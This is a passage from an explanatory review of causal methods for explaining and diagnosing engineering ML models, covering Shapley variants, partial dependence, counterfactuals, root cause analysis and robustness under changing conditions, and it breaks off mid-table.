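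Engineers should choose between the versions based on what they intend to do. Someone worried that a faulty humidity sensor could distort a forecast needs to know whether the model uses the sensor's reading, and Janzing's version shows this without a graph. Someone who plans to change the humidity in the building needs a graph of the causal links between humidity and the other inputs. The conditional version suits neither purpose, although it can show that an input stands in for a quantity the model relies on. The choice is still debated, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that feature importance needs causal context.

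None of the versions shows whether the model's formula is itself causal. The earlier model that predicts rust from the coating alone gives 185 micrometres for a coated girder and 157.5 on average. With only one input, there are no other inputs to average over and no alternative orders, so every version gives the coating a share of +27.5 micrometres. Adding arrows among the inputs cannot help, because the confounder is not an input. Causal Shapley values describe effects on the prediction, which match effects on the rust only if the model correctly predicts the average rust that would result from setting its inputs to any given values.

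The causal version needs only a rough graph. The user sorts the inputs into groups, puts the groups in causal order and states, for each group, whether its members share a hidden cause or influence each other. *shapr* (2025) describes free software that accepts this information and computes the conditional, causes-first and causal versions. For the bicycles, Heskes and colleagues put the long-term trend first, the season second and all the weather variables in a third group. To fill in the missing values, they assumed the inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. Data on buildings would often violate that assumption because they contain yes-or-no features and exact geometric formulas.

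### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one input varies. The analyst sets that input to one value in every record, leaves the other inputs as they are, averages the predictions and repeats the calculation for the next value. The height of the curve at x is Σ_z f(x, z) P(z), where z stands for the other inputs. The statisticians Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie pointed out that this is the same expression as the back-door formula. The curve therefore shows the effect of setting the real quantity to x under three conditions:

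- The other inputs block every back-door path and include no effect of the input on the plot.
- The model predicts the average outcome correctly at every combination of values the calculation uses.
- Each of those combinations can occur.

For the girders, the plot for the coating falls from 250 micrometres for bare steel to 125 for coated steel. These values equal the averages that would result if the owner coated none of the girders or all of them, because the site is the only confounder and the model includes it.

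The plot for the site rises from 75 micrometres inland to 300 by the sea, a difference of 225. But if a site became salty and its owners painted more girders, as owners usually do, the average loss would rise from 95 to 220, a difference of 125. The plot ignores the extra painting because it keeps the proportion of coated girders fixed at one half. The same model and plotting method therefore give the total effect of the coating but only a direct effect of the site. The plots don't show which kind of effect each one gives, so the analyst has to know that an arrow runs from the site to the coating.

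### A neural network as a causal model of itself

A trained neural network is a system of equations in which each neuron's value depends on the values in earlier layers. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) treats those equations as a structural causal model and measures the effect of one input neuron on the output. Its attribution for the value α is E[y | do(x_i = α)] minus the average of that quantity over the values of x_i. Because no input neuron feeds into another, this is the height of the partial dependence plot at α, measured from the curve's average. The attribution describes only how the network responds to its inputs.

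*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) adds arrows between the inputs, so that setting one changes others before they reach the network. It defines the direct effect as the effect of changing the first input while the affected inputs stay at their baseline values, and the indirect effect as the effect of changing only the affected inputs. It describes the total effect as the sum of the two, but this fails when inputs interact. In the girder model, moving a site to the sea while keeping the inland painting rate adds 285 micrometres. Keeping the site inland but painting at the seaside rate subtracts 40 micrometres. The sum is 245, but the total effect is 125, because paint saves more steel where rust is faster.

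A network with millions of neurons is too large to describe neuron by neuron. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) built a coarser description for image classifiers, whose layers consist of filters that respond to patterns in a picture. They reduced each filter's response to a single number and fitted an equation that predicts it from the filters in the layer before. While collecting the data, they switched off a random tenth of the filters in a layer so that the equations would also reflect interventions. An engineer could then estimate the effect of removing a given filter without retraining the network.

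To check the description, they used the fitted equations to classify images and compared the accuracy with that of the original network.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 |
| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 |

The causal model of VGG19 comes close to the network's accuracy, while that of ResNet32 loses a fifth of it. This may be because ResNet32 has connections that skip layers, which a graph with arrows only between neighbouring layers would omit. The causal model of LeNet5 also fails to describe its network, because it scores higher and so must classify some images correctly that the network gets wrong. Even for VGG19, similar accuracy doesn't show that the causal model and the network make the same mistakes, so a better test would count how many images they classify the same way.

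Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, criticise causal methods that treat individual pixels as causes, because the effect of one pixel means little to a person. They also object that these methods assume no unmeasured confounders. For an engineer with a photograph of a cracked beam, a useful explanation would refer to the crack's width and direction. Someone has to define and measure those quantities before a graph can include them.

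### Networks that can use only the arrows of a graph

Developers can build the causal graph into a network instead of explaining the network afterwards. Russo and Toni (2023), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, start from CASTLE, a network that predicts each variable from all the others, with a penalty that discourages loops in the learned graph. They then set the input weights to zero for every arrow the graph forbids and continue training. An expert can inspect the learned graph, delete arrows that make no sense and retrain the network.

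They tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner, so guessing would give 0.5. These are the results with 20,000 training records:

| Network | Arrows it may use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CASTLE, without a fixed graph | 210 | 0.76 |
| Common-sense restrictions only | 116 | 0.77 |
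| Learned graph, cut down to the arrows that predict best | 46 | 0.86 |
| The same graph after removing absurd arrows | 30 | 0.86 |

The learned graph with 46 arrows included some from income to age and sex. Removing them left the score unchanged, so the graph's good predictions had not revealed that part of it was nonsense. Most of the improvement came from cutting weak arrows, which simplifies the model and requires no causal knowledge. The common-sense restrictions, the only causal knowledge people supplied in advance, added about 0.01.

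In Russo and Toni's test on 20,000 records of Californian house prices, using a fixed graph raised the mean squared error from 0.66 to 1.02, which contradicts their claim that the method reduces predictive performance by at most 1 per cent. The graph did reduce the error in most of the smaller samples. In simulations where they supplied a fifth of the true arrows, the error fell by up to 15 per cent on small samples, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

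The method guarantees that an input has no direct route into the network's prediction if the graph has no arrow from that input to the outcome. A structural engineer could use this to rule out a model that predicts a column's fire resistance from the name of the laboratory that tested it. The guarantee does not cover the shape or size of the remaining effects, which the hidden layers still determine. Zapata Gonzalez's approach uses a separate model for each variable, which makes those effects easier to read.

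### Is explainable AI "causality in disguise"?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, makes the much broader claim that researchers disagree about explanation methods because they have ignored the standard for judging them, which is the causal model of the system in question. The paper sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two concern the data, such as what factors generated them. Two concern the model, such as how it turns inputs into outputs. The last two concern a single decision, such as whether a different input would have changed it.

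Karimi gives two theorems. The first is that, if there are no loops and no unmeasured confounders, anyone with the true structural causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely. The second is that any other causal model will give a wrong answer to at least one question.

Both theorems follow almost directly from how the paper sets up the problem. It defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, so having that model must be enough. The second theorem assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, so a wrong model must get at least one answer wrong. Karimi denies that this is circular and compares the true model to the best possible classifier, which nobody has but which defines how accurate predictions can be. This is a reasonable way to set a standard, but it is a weaker result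 than a proof that explanations need causal models.

An engineer also rarely asks all six questions at once, and correctly answering the one that matters for a decision is far less demanding than answering all six. For example, to find the effect of coating every girder, an engineer needs the records and the knowledge that the site is the only confounder, but not the equations or the distribution of the noise.

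The theorems also refer to a single true model of the process that generated the data, and that model does not contain the trained network. One network may predict rust from the coating alone and another from the coating and the site. An engineer cannot determine from the true equations for rust which network a contractor has installed. Karimi elsewhere assigns questions about how a network works to a causal model of the network itself. This is sensible, but it means that the six questions need two causal models.

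Karimi admits that finding the true model is as hard as the original problem and prefers that researchers tackle it openly. The paper also accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the need for causal grounding depends on the user's goal. It also reports the opposing view that people explain physical events in terms of objects and forces, which causal graphs represent poorly. This objection has some merit in engineering. A structural engineer explains a collapse by tracing loads through members, and a graph of summary variables such as span and steel grade can leave out the geometry that explanation depends on.

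### Deriving explanations from a causal model

If a causal model is available, an explanation can come straight from its equations. In *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) propose a procedure that starts from a variable with an unusual value and works back along the arrows. At each step it checks whether the cause is above or below its average, and whether the direction of its effect fits the unusual value. For a patient with poor mobility, the explanation is that the patient's health is poor, mostly because of old age and despite a good diet. They also show that an existing method, described as causal by its developers, does not always give causal explanations, even for data from a known causal model.

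*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) does not require a known causal model. It applies the FCI discovery algorithm to the data and turns each arrow in the resulting graph into an argument for or against an outcome. The paper demonstrates the method on Titanic passenger data and diabetes records. The sign of the correlation between two variables determines whether the arrow between them counts as support or opposition, so even a correct graph can produce a wrong argument. In the girder records, coated steel has lost more metal than bare steel, so the correct arrow from coating to rust would become an argument that the paint causes the rust.

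### SHAP rankings beside known effects

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, train a neural network to estimate causal effects directly from a table of data. The training tables come from simulated causal models, so the true effects are known and serve as training targets. The target for each input is the change in the outcome caused by raising that input from one standard deviation below its average to one above, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. After 150,000 training steps, the network estimates the effects of all the inputs in a new table at once.

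The comparison with SHAP covers 500 new simulated systems of each kind. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the true effects, where 1 is perfect.

| Simulated system | SHAP | Plain correlation | DirectLiNGAM | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise, 5 inputs | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Linear, other noise, 5 inputs | 0.51 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Linear, other noise, 13 inputs | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
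| Polynomial, 5 inputs | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Random neural networks, 5 inputs | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Hidden confounder, 5 inputs | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Mixed types of variable, 5 inputs | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

SHAP never did better than the plain correlation between an input and the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues do not present this as a fault in SHAP, which measures how much an input helps a prediction. The low figures matter to anyone who uses a SHAP ranking to decide what to change. One source of error is an early cause that acts through other inputs, such as storey height in a model that already includes the building's volume and wall area. Another is an input that the outcome affects, such as a repair bill in a model of machine failure. The bill would predict failures very well, but changing it would not prevent them.

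An important limitation of FADO's scores is that the test systems belonged to the same families as the training systems. On real data, FADO made the mistake it was meant to avoid. Flaxman and colleagues took data from a marketing experiment in which a company e-mailed randomly chosen customers, and added a column consisting of the outcome plus noise. Changing that column could not affect the outcome, but SHAP ranked it first and FADO gave it a large effect of 1.03. FADO's estimate for the e-mail was −0.01, although the experiment found that it had an effect. Across 124 other randomised trials, without such added columns, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.96 for a method designed for that task. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking inputs, not for estimating the size of effects.

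FADO also uses only the data table, not a predictive model. It can show an engineer that the input a model relies on most heavily probably has no effect on the outcome, which is a good reason to investigate further, but it cannot explain how the model uses that input.

A study of hospital records is more favourable to ordinary importance scores. Hou, Rabbani and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction*, ranked clinical variables by their importance to a tree-based classifier and by their strength in a discovered causal graph, and the two rankings were strongly correlated. But the causal discovery methods needed a continuous outcome, so Hou and colleagues replaced the diagnosis with a neural network's estimate of its probability, and kept only the patients whom the network classified correctly. Because that estimate is a function of the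 clinical variables, a graph fitted to it would contain links from those variables even if none of them caused heart failure. The two rankings may therefore agree because both reflect what predicts the diagnosis.

Neither study covers a building, a bridge or a production line, and the closest test uses the light tunnel built by Gamella and colleagues, where the true effects can be measured. Flaxman and colleagues ran FADO on resampled versions of the tunnel's data to see how much each estimate varied. The estimates that varied most also tended to be the least accurate, and the average error fell steadily as they were discarded. An engineer could use the same check on plant data to decide which estimated effects to test first.

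## How can a causal model explain a single failure?

After a gearbox breaks, an investigator wants to know what would have prevented that failure. Answering this counterfactual question requires the equations of a structural causal model as well as its graph. An average causal effect is not enough. For example, Yang and Bequette estimated how more scrap affects steel batches in general, but we cannot tell from that estimate whether a particular clogged batch would have flowed freely with less.

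### One gearbox at a lower load

Suppose that the load L on a gearbox, in kilowatts, heats its oil to a temperature T, in degrees, and that hot oil wears away D micrometres of metal. With invented numbers:

- T = 20 + 0.5L + u
- D = 0.1T + v

The noise terms u and v average to zero. An inspector finds a gearbox with L = 80, T = 70 and D = 8, and asks how much metal it would have lost at a load of 60. Pearl's method answers this in three steps.

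1. Infer the noise from what happened. The load alone predicts 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 degrees, so u = 10. The temperature alone predicts 7 micrometres of wear, so v = 1.
2. Change the cause. Set L = 60 and keep u = 10 and v = 1, because they describe this gearbox.
3. Recompute the effects. The temperature becomes 20 + 30 + 10 = 60 degrees, and the wear becomes 6 + 1 = 7 micrometres.

The lower load would have reduced this gearbox's wear by 1 micrometre. An average gearbox at a load of 60 wears by only 5 micrometres, but this one ran hot and wore quickly for reasons other than load. The same steps can be used to estimate the effect of other changes, such as cleaning the oil cooler. If a clogged cooler explains the extra 10 degrees, a clean one would have given u = 0 and 7 micrometres of wear, the same as reducing the load.

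Keeping u fixed assumes that the clogged cooler adds 10 degrees at any load. It might instead add heat in proportion to the load, in which case it would add 7.5 degrees at a load of 60 and the wear would be 6.75 micrometres. Records could distinguish these two cases, because temperatures would vary more at high loads in the second.

### Why the graph and the data are not enough

Some pairs of models agree on every record and every experiment but still give different counterfactuals. Suppose that v follows a bell curve around zero, and replace the equation for wear with this one:

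- D = 0.1T + v when T is 65 or more
- D = 0.1T − v when T is below 65

This could describe an alloy whose composition weakens it when hot and strengthens it when cool. Because v is as likely to be 1 as −1, both equations give the same spread of wear across gearboxes at any given temperature, whether the temperature arose naturally or an engineer set it. The graph is also the same. But for the gearbox in question, the new equation gives 6 − 1 = 5 micrometres at the lower load, not 7. *Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables* (2022) points out that several sets of equations can fit the same data and imply different counterfactuals.

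The investigator could run the same gearbox at a load of 60 with the clogged cooler still in place, which would test the equation for temperature. But the investigator can't repeat the wear on the same gear, and a new gear would have its own value of v. Experiments on many gears can measure the distribution of wear at each temperature, but not how much a gear that wore a certain amount at 70 degrees would have worn at 60.

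*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) proves that data can determine counterfactuals under the extra assumption that each noise term is a single number and the outcome always moves in the same direction as that number rises. The alloy breaks this condition. When the condition holds, a gear that wears more than 84 per cent of gears at 70 degrees would also do so at 60. The paper also gives a counterexample in which the noise has several dimensions and the data do not determine the counterfactual. In a gearbox, v may combine dirt in the oil with misaligned shafts. Two gears could lose the same amount of metal for these different reasons, and a lower load might help only one of them. The paper therefore proposes measuring how much the answers of equally well-fitting models differ, since a small difference may not matter in practice.

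For a yes-or-no outcome, an experiment can at least set limits on the chance that a change would have prevented a failure. Suppose engineers assign loads at random, and 30 in 100 gearboxes break at the high load and 10 in 100 at the low one. At most 10 of the 30 would also have broken at the low load, so a gearbox that broke at the high load had at least a 67 per cent chance of surviving the low one. The chance could be as high as 100 per cent, if the gearboxes that break at the low load would all survive the high one. If a higher load never protects a gearbox, the chance is exactly 67 per cent. This assumption is usually safe, although roller bearings can skid and wear when the load is too light. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) reviews general methods for computing such limits, and algorithms for deciding which counterfactuals can be determined exactly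 from a graph and experimental data.

### Telling a source from its symptoms

An investigator often does not know which variable to change in the counterfactual. Root cause analysis searches for that variable among many unusual readings. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) describes this search as an implicit counterfactual question. It assumes that most mechanisms in the system worked as expected and only a few caused the failure.

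The variable with the most unusual reading is not always the source of a failure. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, give an example in which Y = X + N, where X and the noise N each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If X = 2 and N = 1, then Y = 3. Y is about 2.1 standard deviations from its average and X is 2, so Y is the larger outlier. But given X = 2, Y = 3 is unremarkable, since N is 1 or more about 16 per cent of the time. Janzing and colleagues therefore score each variable by how unexpected it is given its direct causes.

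Suppose the gearbox's loads average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and u and v have standard deviations of 4 and 1. The table compares the two ways of scoring.

| Variable | Observed | Usual average | Standard deviations from average | Predicted from its direct causes | Standard deviations from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 80 | 60 | 2.0 | no causes in the graph | 2.0 |
| Temperature | 70 | 50 | 3.1 | 60 | 2.5 |
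| Wear | 8 | 5 | 2.5 | 7 | 1.0 |

The wear is unusual mostly because the temperature is high. The high load explains part of this, but the temperature is still 10 degrees too high for that load, so something also went wrong with the cooling. The investigator should find out why the load was high and inspect the cooler.

A variable's contribution to a failure is different from how unusual its value was. The gearbox lost 3 micrometres more than usual, and the extra load, the extra heat and v each account for 1 micrometre. But about one gearbox in six has a v at least that large, so it is hardly a fault. Janzing and colleagues combine the two ideas by measuring how improbable the final outcome was, on a logarithmic scale, and dividing that figure among the noise terms. Like SHAP, their method averages over the orders in which the terms can be considered. In their example, Y reaches 3 or more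 only 1.7 per cent of the time. Knowing only X raises this to 16 per cent, while knowing only N raises it to 2.3 per cent. Averaging over the two orders gives X about 74 per cent of the responsibility.

These calculations need the right graph. If the graph had no arrow from load to temperature, the whole 20-degree excess would be attributed to the cooling. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for data from before and during a fault. Leaving out arrows can enlarge the smallest set of sources that accounts for the change but never shrink it, provided the graph can still reproduce both data sets. Adding arrows can shrink the set but never enlarge it. In the paper's example, the true sources are W and X. The set also includes the symptom Z if the graph has too few arrows, and may include only W if it has too many.

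### Hidden causes and the light tunnel

A hidden common cause can make a symptom look like a source even when every arrow between recorded variables is right. Suppose dirty oil both heats a gearbox and wears its gears, and nobody records the dirt. In normal operation, hot oil is often dirty oil, so gears at 70 degrees wear quickly. Then a batch of faulty coolers heats many gearboxes whose oil is clean. Average wear at 70 degrees falls, although heat and dirt still damage gears as before. A method that checks wear against temperature would wrongly report a second fault in the gears. Temperature is a collider between the faulty coolers and the dirt, so holding it fixed links the cooler fault to the wear.

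RCA-DCM, the method of Rahman and colleagues, allows for such causes by building pairs of neural causal models, one for normal operation and one for the fault. It tests each variable in turn by requiring both models to use the same equation for it, while all the other equations may differ. If no such pair can reproduce both sets of data, the variable's equation must have changed, and the variable is a root cause. In practice no model fits perfectly, so the method ranks the variables by how badly the best pair fits.

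Rahman and colleagues tested RCA-DCM on the light tunnel built by Gamella and colleagues. Each of the 52 faults was a deliberate change, strong or weak, to one of the tunnel's variables, so the true cause was known from the experiment. They compared 1,000 measurements made during each fault with 10,000 normal ones. They then repeated the test with the changed variable removed from the data, so the correct answer became the one to seven variables that variable directly affects.

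The table gives the perfect recovery rate, the percentage of cases in which the true causes rank at the top. If there are three causes, for example, they must be the first three in the ranking. RCG and RCD are earlier causal methods that assume no hidden common causes.

| Condition | RCA-DCM | RCG | RCD | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause recorded | 88 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Cause hidden | 87 | 50 | 69 | 73 |
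| Cause hidden, several variables to find | 63 | 13 | 0 | 25 |

RCA-DCM is therefore worse when the data include the cause and better when they don't. (The paper's abstract gives RCA-DCM's score for hidden causes as 84.6 per cent, which is one case fewer.) An engineer who doesn't know whether the sensors cover the fault wouldn't know which method is likely to do better.

Under this score, finding two of three causes counts as a failure. But the test is easier than real use in one way, because the evaluation uses the true number of causes to decide how far down the ranking to look, and an engineer would have to guess where to stop. When a cause is hidden, a perfect score means finding the variables next to the fault, and someone still has to work out from them what the fault was.

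RCA-DCM also explains a change in behaviour that lasts for many measurements, not a single event. In simulations with 1,000 normal records, cutting the number of faulty records from 1,000 to 100 reduced its perfect recovery rate from 63 to 27 per cent. BARO, which only ranks variables by how much they shifted, reached 35 per cent. A machine that breaks within seconds may leave fewer than 100 useful records.

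### Software faults and plant faults

Rahman and colleagues tested RCA-DCM on two test versions of online shops, each made up of many small programs called services. They analysed 125 artificial faults in each shop, such as an overloaded processor. RCA-DCM ranked the faulty service first in 88 per cent of cases in one shop and 78 per cent in the other, compared with 75 and 71 per cent for the best competing methods.

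These results are weak evidence for causal graphs. RCA-DCM used a generic graph, in which every service could affect the one under test and all shared a hidden cause, rather than a real graph of the services. Two competing methods, CIRCA and RCG, used the true map of which service calls which. In the first shop they scored 65 and 54 per cent, below the 75 per cent scored by NSigma, a statistical method that uses no graph.

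Faults in software are easier to locate than faults in a plant. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, explain that an artificial fault in a software service usually pushes that service's own measurements far above normal. When they ranked sensors by the size of this rise, the true cause was in the top 15 for 98 to 100 per cent of software faults, but for only 35 to 64 per cent of faults in water plants and building controls.

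Control loops can make the cause of a failure hard to find. Suppose a room sensor starts reading 2 degrees too low. The thermostat adds heat until the reading is back at 20 degrees, and the room settles at 22. The faulty sensor shows its usual value, while the heater's output and the energy bill are unusually high. A good causal model could still find the fault, because the reading is too low for that much heat. In the tests by Muhammad and colleagues, however, methods that learned a causal graph never clearly beat the best statistical method on plant data. This held whether they learned the graph from the short period of the fault, from several days of normal operation, or from a shortlist certain to contain the cause.

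A written description of the plant helped more. Muhammad and colleagues gave a language model the shortlist, the evidence on each sensor and a short document about the system. On every benchmark, when the shortlist contained the true cause, the model ranked it first more often than the best rival did, by 7 to 18 percentage points. The document includes causal knowledge, such as which component feeds which, but nobody had to turn it into a graph.

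### An assembly line with missing parts

In *CausalTrace*, Shyalika, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant for factory operators and test it on a university assembly line that repeatedly builds and dismantles a model rocket. The data cover 285 cycles over 30 hours, and the faults were missing parts, such as the rocket's nose. CausalTrace learned a causal graph of eight variables and ranked possible causes by how far each sensor's reading was outside its normal range and how strongly the graph linked that sensor to the fault.

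Experts defined the correct causes for each type of fault. CausalTrace scored 94 per cent for the quality of its top three answers, compared with 44 per cent for a ranking by correlation. The comparison does not show how much the causal graph contributed, because CausalTrace also used the normal range of each sensor at each stage of the cycle, which experts had supplied, while the ranking used only correlation. A better test would give the same ranges to a method without a graph.

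Six people, three of them manufacturing experts, and two language models separately scored the assistant's written answers by comparing them with answers from experts and manuals. The people gave an average of 4.59 out of 5, and the models gave 4.19 and 4.32. The model that gave 4.32 also writes the assistant's answers, so it was partly scoring its own output. The scores measure agreement with the reference answers, but they don't measure whether the assistant helps an operator find a fault sooner.

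CausalTrace also has a check that its developers call counterfactual. It predicts how much B should change when A rises, and compares this with the difference in B between records where A is high and records where A is low. That difference is an association, and for the rusting girders the association had the opposite sign to the true effect of coating. In such a case, the check would give a large error for a correct causal effect and a small error for a wrong one that matched the association.

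### Diagnosing a system with partial knowledge

Tonon and colleagues developed RADICE, a tool that accepts partial expert knowledge of a causal graph, and tested it mostly on simulated systems of 5 to 25 variables. They introduced a fault in one variable of each system, so the real cause was known. The table shows how often RADICE's list of suspects included that cause, and the average share of the list that was correct.

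| Variables | Cause found, no expert knowledge | Share of list correct | Cause found, with expert knowledge | Share of list correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 45% | 86% | 48% |
| 10 | 62% | 39% | 76% | 39% |
| 15 | 56% | 33% | 72% | 38% |
| 25 | 16% | 11% | 42% | 23% |

The "expert knowledge" was half the arrows of the true graph and the correct causal order of its levels. A real expert would make mistakes, so the figures on the right are probably optimistic. Even with this help, RADICE missed the cause more often than it found it in the largest system, which is small compared with a factory. Most of the improvement came from knowing the order, which an engineer can often read off a process diagram.

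Tonon and colleagues also applied RADICE to two sudden drops in the share of messages that an online advertising system delivered. Domain experts confirmed that the causes it identified matched those they had found by hand. This test covers only two cases and is less independent than the simulations, because experts had also supplied nine arrows and the rules for ruling out possible causes.

### Alarm records from a chip factory

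Many factories have written alarm logs rather than continuous measurements. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LMT*, combine the wording of alarms with their timing. A language model scores each alarm, without its time, on how much it sounds like a cause and how much like a consequence. These scores set a starting probability for each possible arrow between groups of alarms. The method then fits a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones, and strengthens an arrow from one group to another if alarms in the second tend to follow alarms in the first.

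Xiao and colleagues tested the method on simulated alarms, using a random graph as the true one and alarm texts written by GPT-5. With 500 alarms in five groups, the method found 94 per cent of the true arrows, and 16 per cent of the arrows it reported were false. With 16 groups, it found 65 per cent, and a third of the arrows it reported were false. The alarms' wording helped most when there were few alarms. With 50 alarms in five groups, the graph had 2.8 errors on average, compared with 6.8 when every arrow started with the same probability. Oddly, doubling the number of alarms from 500 to 1,000 increased the errors in all three sizes of graph. Because a language model wrote the texts, another one may have found them easier to interpret than the terse messages of a real controller.

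The real case had 97 alarms from one week, from machines that load chips into electrical testers. No true graph exists for these machines, so Xiao and colleagues judged the result themselves by whether each arrow made sense. They concluded that alarms at the test site lead to alarms at the input side, because a jam stops the machine and the input alarms appear when staff clear and restart it. This is plausible, and useful for planning maintenance. But chips also travel from the input to the test site, so a badly loaded chip could cause a jam there. The method does not allow loops, so its graph cannot show both effects.

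An arrow between groups of alarms also does not explain any one alarm, but the fitted rates could help. If alarms at the input normally occur at a rate of 0.1 an hour, and a recent jam has raised that rate by 0.3, the model implies a 75 per cent chance that the jam triggered an alarm at that moment. Xiao and colleagues do not report such probabilities, which would depend on the graph being right.

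### Combining engineering knowledge with discovery

Perivolaki, King and Moulitsas argue in *Causal Inference for Root Cause Analysis in Safety-Critical Engineering Systems* (2026) that neither engineering knowledge nor causal discovery is enough alone. A causal discovery algorithm working only from data can produce a physically impossible graph, in which a downstream symptom causes an upstream fault. Engineering diagrams and lists of failure modes avoid such errors but may leave out causal paths that appear only in operating data. Perivolaki and her coauthors propose ruling out impossible arrows in advance, running several discovery algorithms, and giving each remaining arrow a confidence score based on how many algorithms find it and how well it fits existing knowledge.

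Agreement between algorithms justifies only limited confidence. The proposed candidates, PC, GES and DirectLiNGAM, all assume that there are no hidden common causes, so one unrecorded variable could cause the same error in all three.

The planned test concerns aircraft engines that burn different amounts of fuel although they were built to the same specification. Engineers currently look for correlations between fuel use and measurements of the parts. Manufacturing comes before testing, so the direction of most arrows in the causal graph is clear, but an unrecorded difference between batches could affect both fuel use and several of the measurements.

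The work is in the first year of a six-year part-time doctorate, and all four of its research questions are still untested:

- how to turn engineering documents into limits on the search for a graph;
- how to express uncertainty about a graph so that engineers can use it in safety decisions;
- whether an investigation based on causes is more accurate, faster or easier to interpret than one based on correlations;
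- whether the findings of one investigation can speed up the next.

Accuracy and speed matter most to a company deciding whether to change its methods, and existing correlation-based investigations provide a baseline. Comparing causal models with that baseline on accuracy would require faults whose cause engineers can confirm afterwards, for example by replacing a suspect part and running the same engine again.

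## Do causal models predict better when conditions change?

Engineers often fit a model to one building, plant or season and then use it in another. On real data, models that use every available input have usually predicted better than models restricted to causes, even in new conditions. Advocates of causal models expect them to lose less accuracy when conditions change, and a mathematical argument supports this under certain assumptions. Several engineering studies report gains from causal methods, but few show that the gains came from the causal graph.

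### Why the link to direct causes should last

Suppose the weather or the operating policy changes, but a structural causal model's equation for the outcome Y and the distribution of its noise stay the same. As long as the noise is independent of the direct causes, the outcome has the same distribution as before for any given values of those causes. This property is called the invariance of causal mechanisms, and it can be written as P_e(Y | C) = P_e′(Y | C), where C is the set of all direct causes and e and e′ are the old and new conditions. Other inputs may lose their link to the outcome when conditions change.

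Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, restate a theorem that builds on this. If the inputs can change by any amount, a model that predicts from the outcome's direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error. The theorem requires that the inputs include every direct cause and that the change does not affect how those causes produce the outcome. Another model may do better under a mild change, since the theorem covers only the worst case.

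The cooling of an office can illustrate both points. Suppose cooling energy Y depends on the number of occupants C₁ and the outdoor temperature C₂. A sensor records carbon dioxide, X, which rises when more people are present and falls on warm days, when they open the windows. Carbon dioxide itself has no effect on cooling energy:

- Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
- X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) uses these equations but not the office example. Each quantity is measured relative to its usual average, and C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1.

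If nobody counts the occupants, the best prediction from temperature alone is C₂. Adding carbon dioxide improves the prediction to 1.5C₂ + 0.5X, because X + C₂ equals the number of occupants plus noise, and the best estimate of that number is half the sum. The table gives the average squared error of three models fitted under the usual conditions.

| Change in conditions | Temperature only | Temperature and carbon dioxide | Temperature and occupants |
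|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Outdoor temperature 2 units higher | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Occupants 2 units higher | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Carbon dioxide sensor reads 1 unit too high | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| Carbon dioxide sensor reads 2 units too high | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The model with both causes has the same error in every row, as the theorem predicts. The model with temperature alone uses only a true cause, but its error triples when more people come to work. The relation between temperature and the outcome depends on a missing cause U (here the occupants), through P_e(Y | C₂) = ∫ P(Y | C₂, U) P_e(U | C₂) dU, and the second factor changes with the conditions. Including carbon dioxide improves predictions unless the sensor is off by more than about 1.4 units.

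Whether to use the non-causal input therefore depends on what has changed. Zuo and Wang propose choosing the inputs separately for each new setting, using patterns in the inputs themselves, such as their variances and correlations. Their method learns from several past settings which patterns accompany an unreliable input. It improved predictions in simulations and in two applications, though only slightly in the one that used census income data.

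Zuo and Wang also prove a limit of the method, which the office example illustrates. The temperature and carbon dioxide readings are identical whether occupancy rises by two units or the sensor reads two units too high. The engineer should keep the sensor as an input in the first case and drop it in the second, but no summary of the readings can show which case applies.

### Sixteen tasks in health and social data

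Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 classification tasks, such as predicting diabetes, unemployment, poverty, voting and death in hospital. Each dataset covers several domains, or groups of cases that differ in some way, such as people of different races in the diabetes task. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some domains and tested them on others.

They sorted the inputs by consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. The table shows the rules and how they applied to diabetes.

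| Group of inputs | Rule | Examples for diabetes | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
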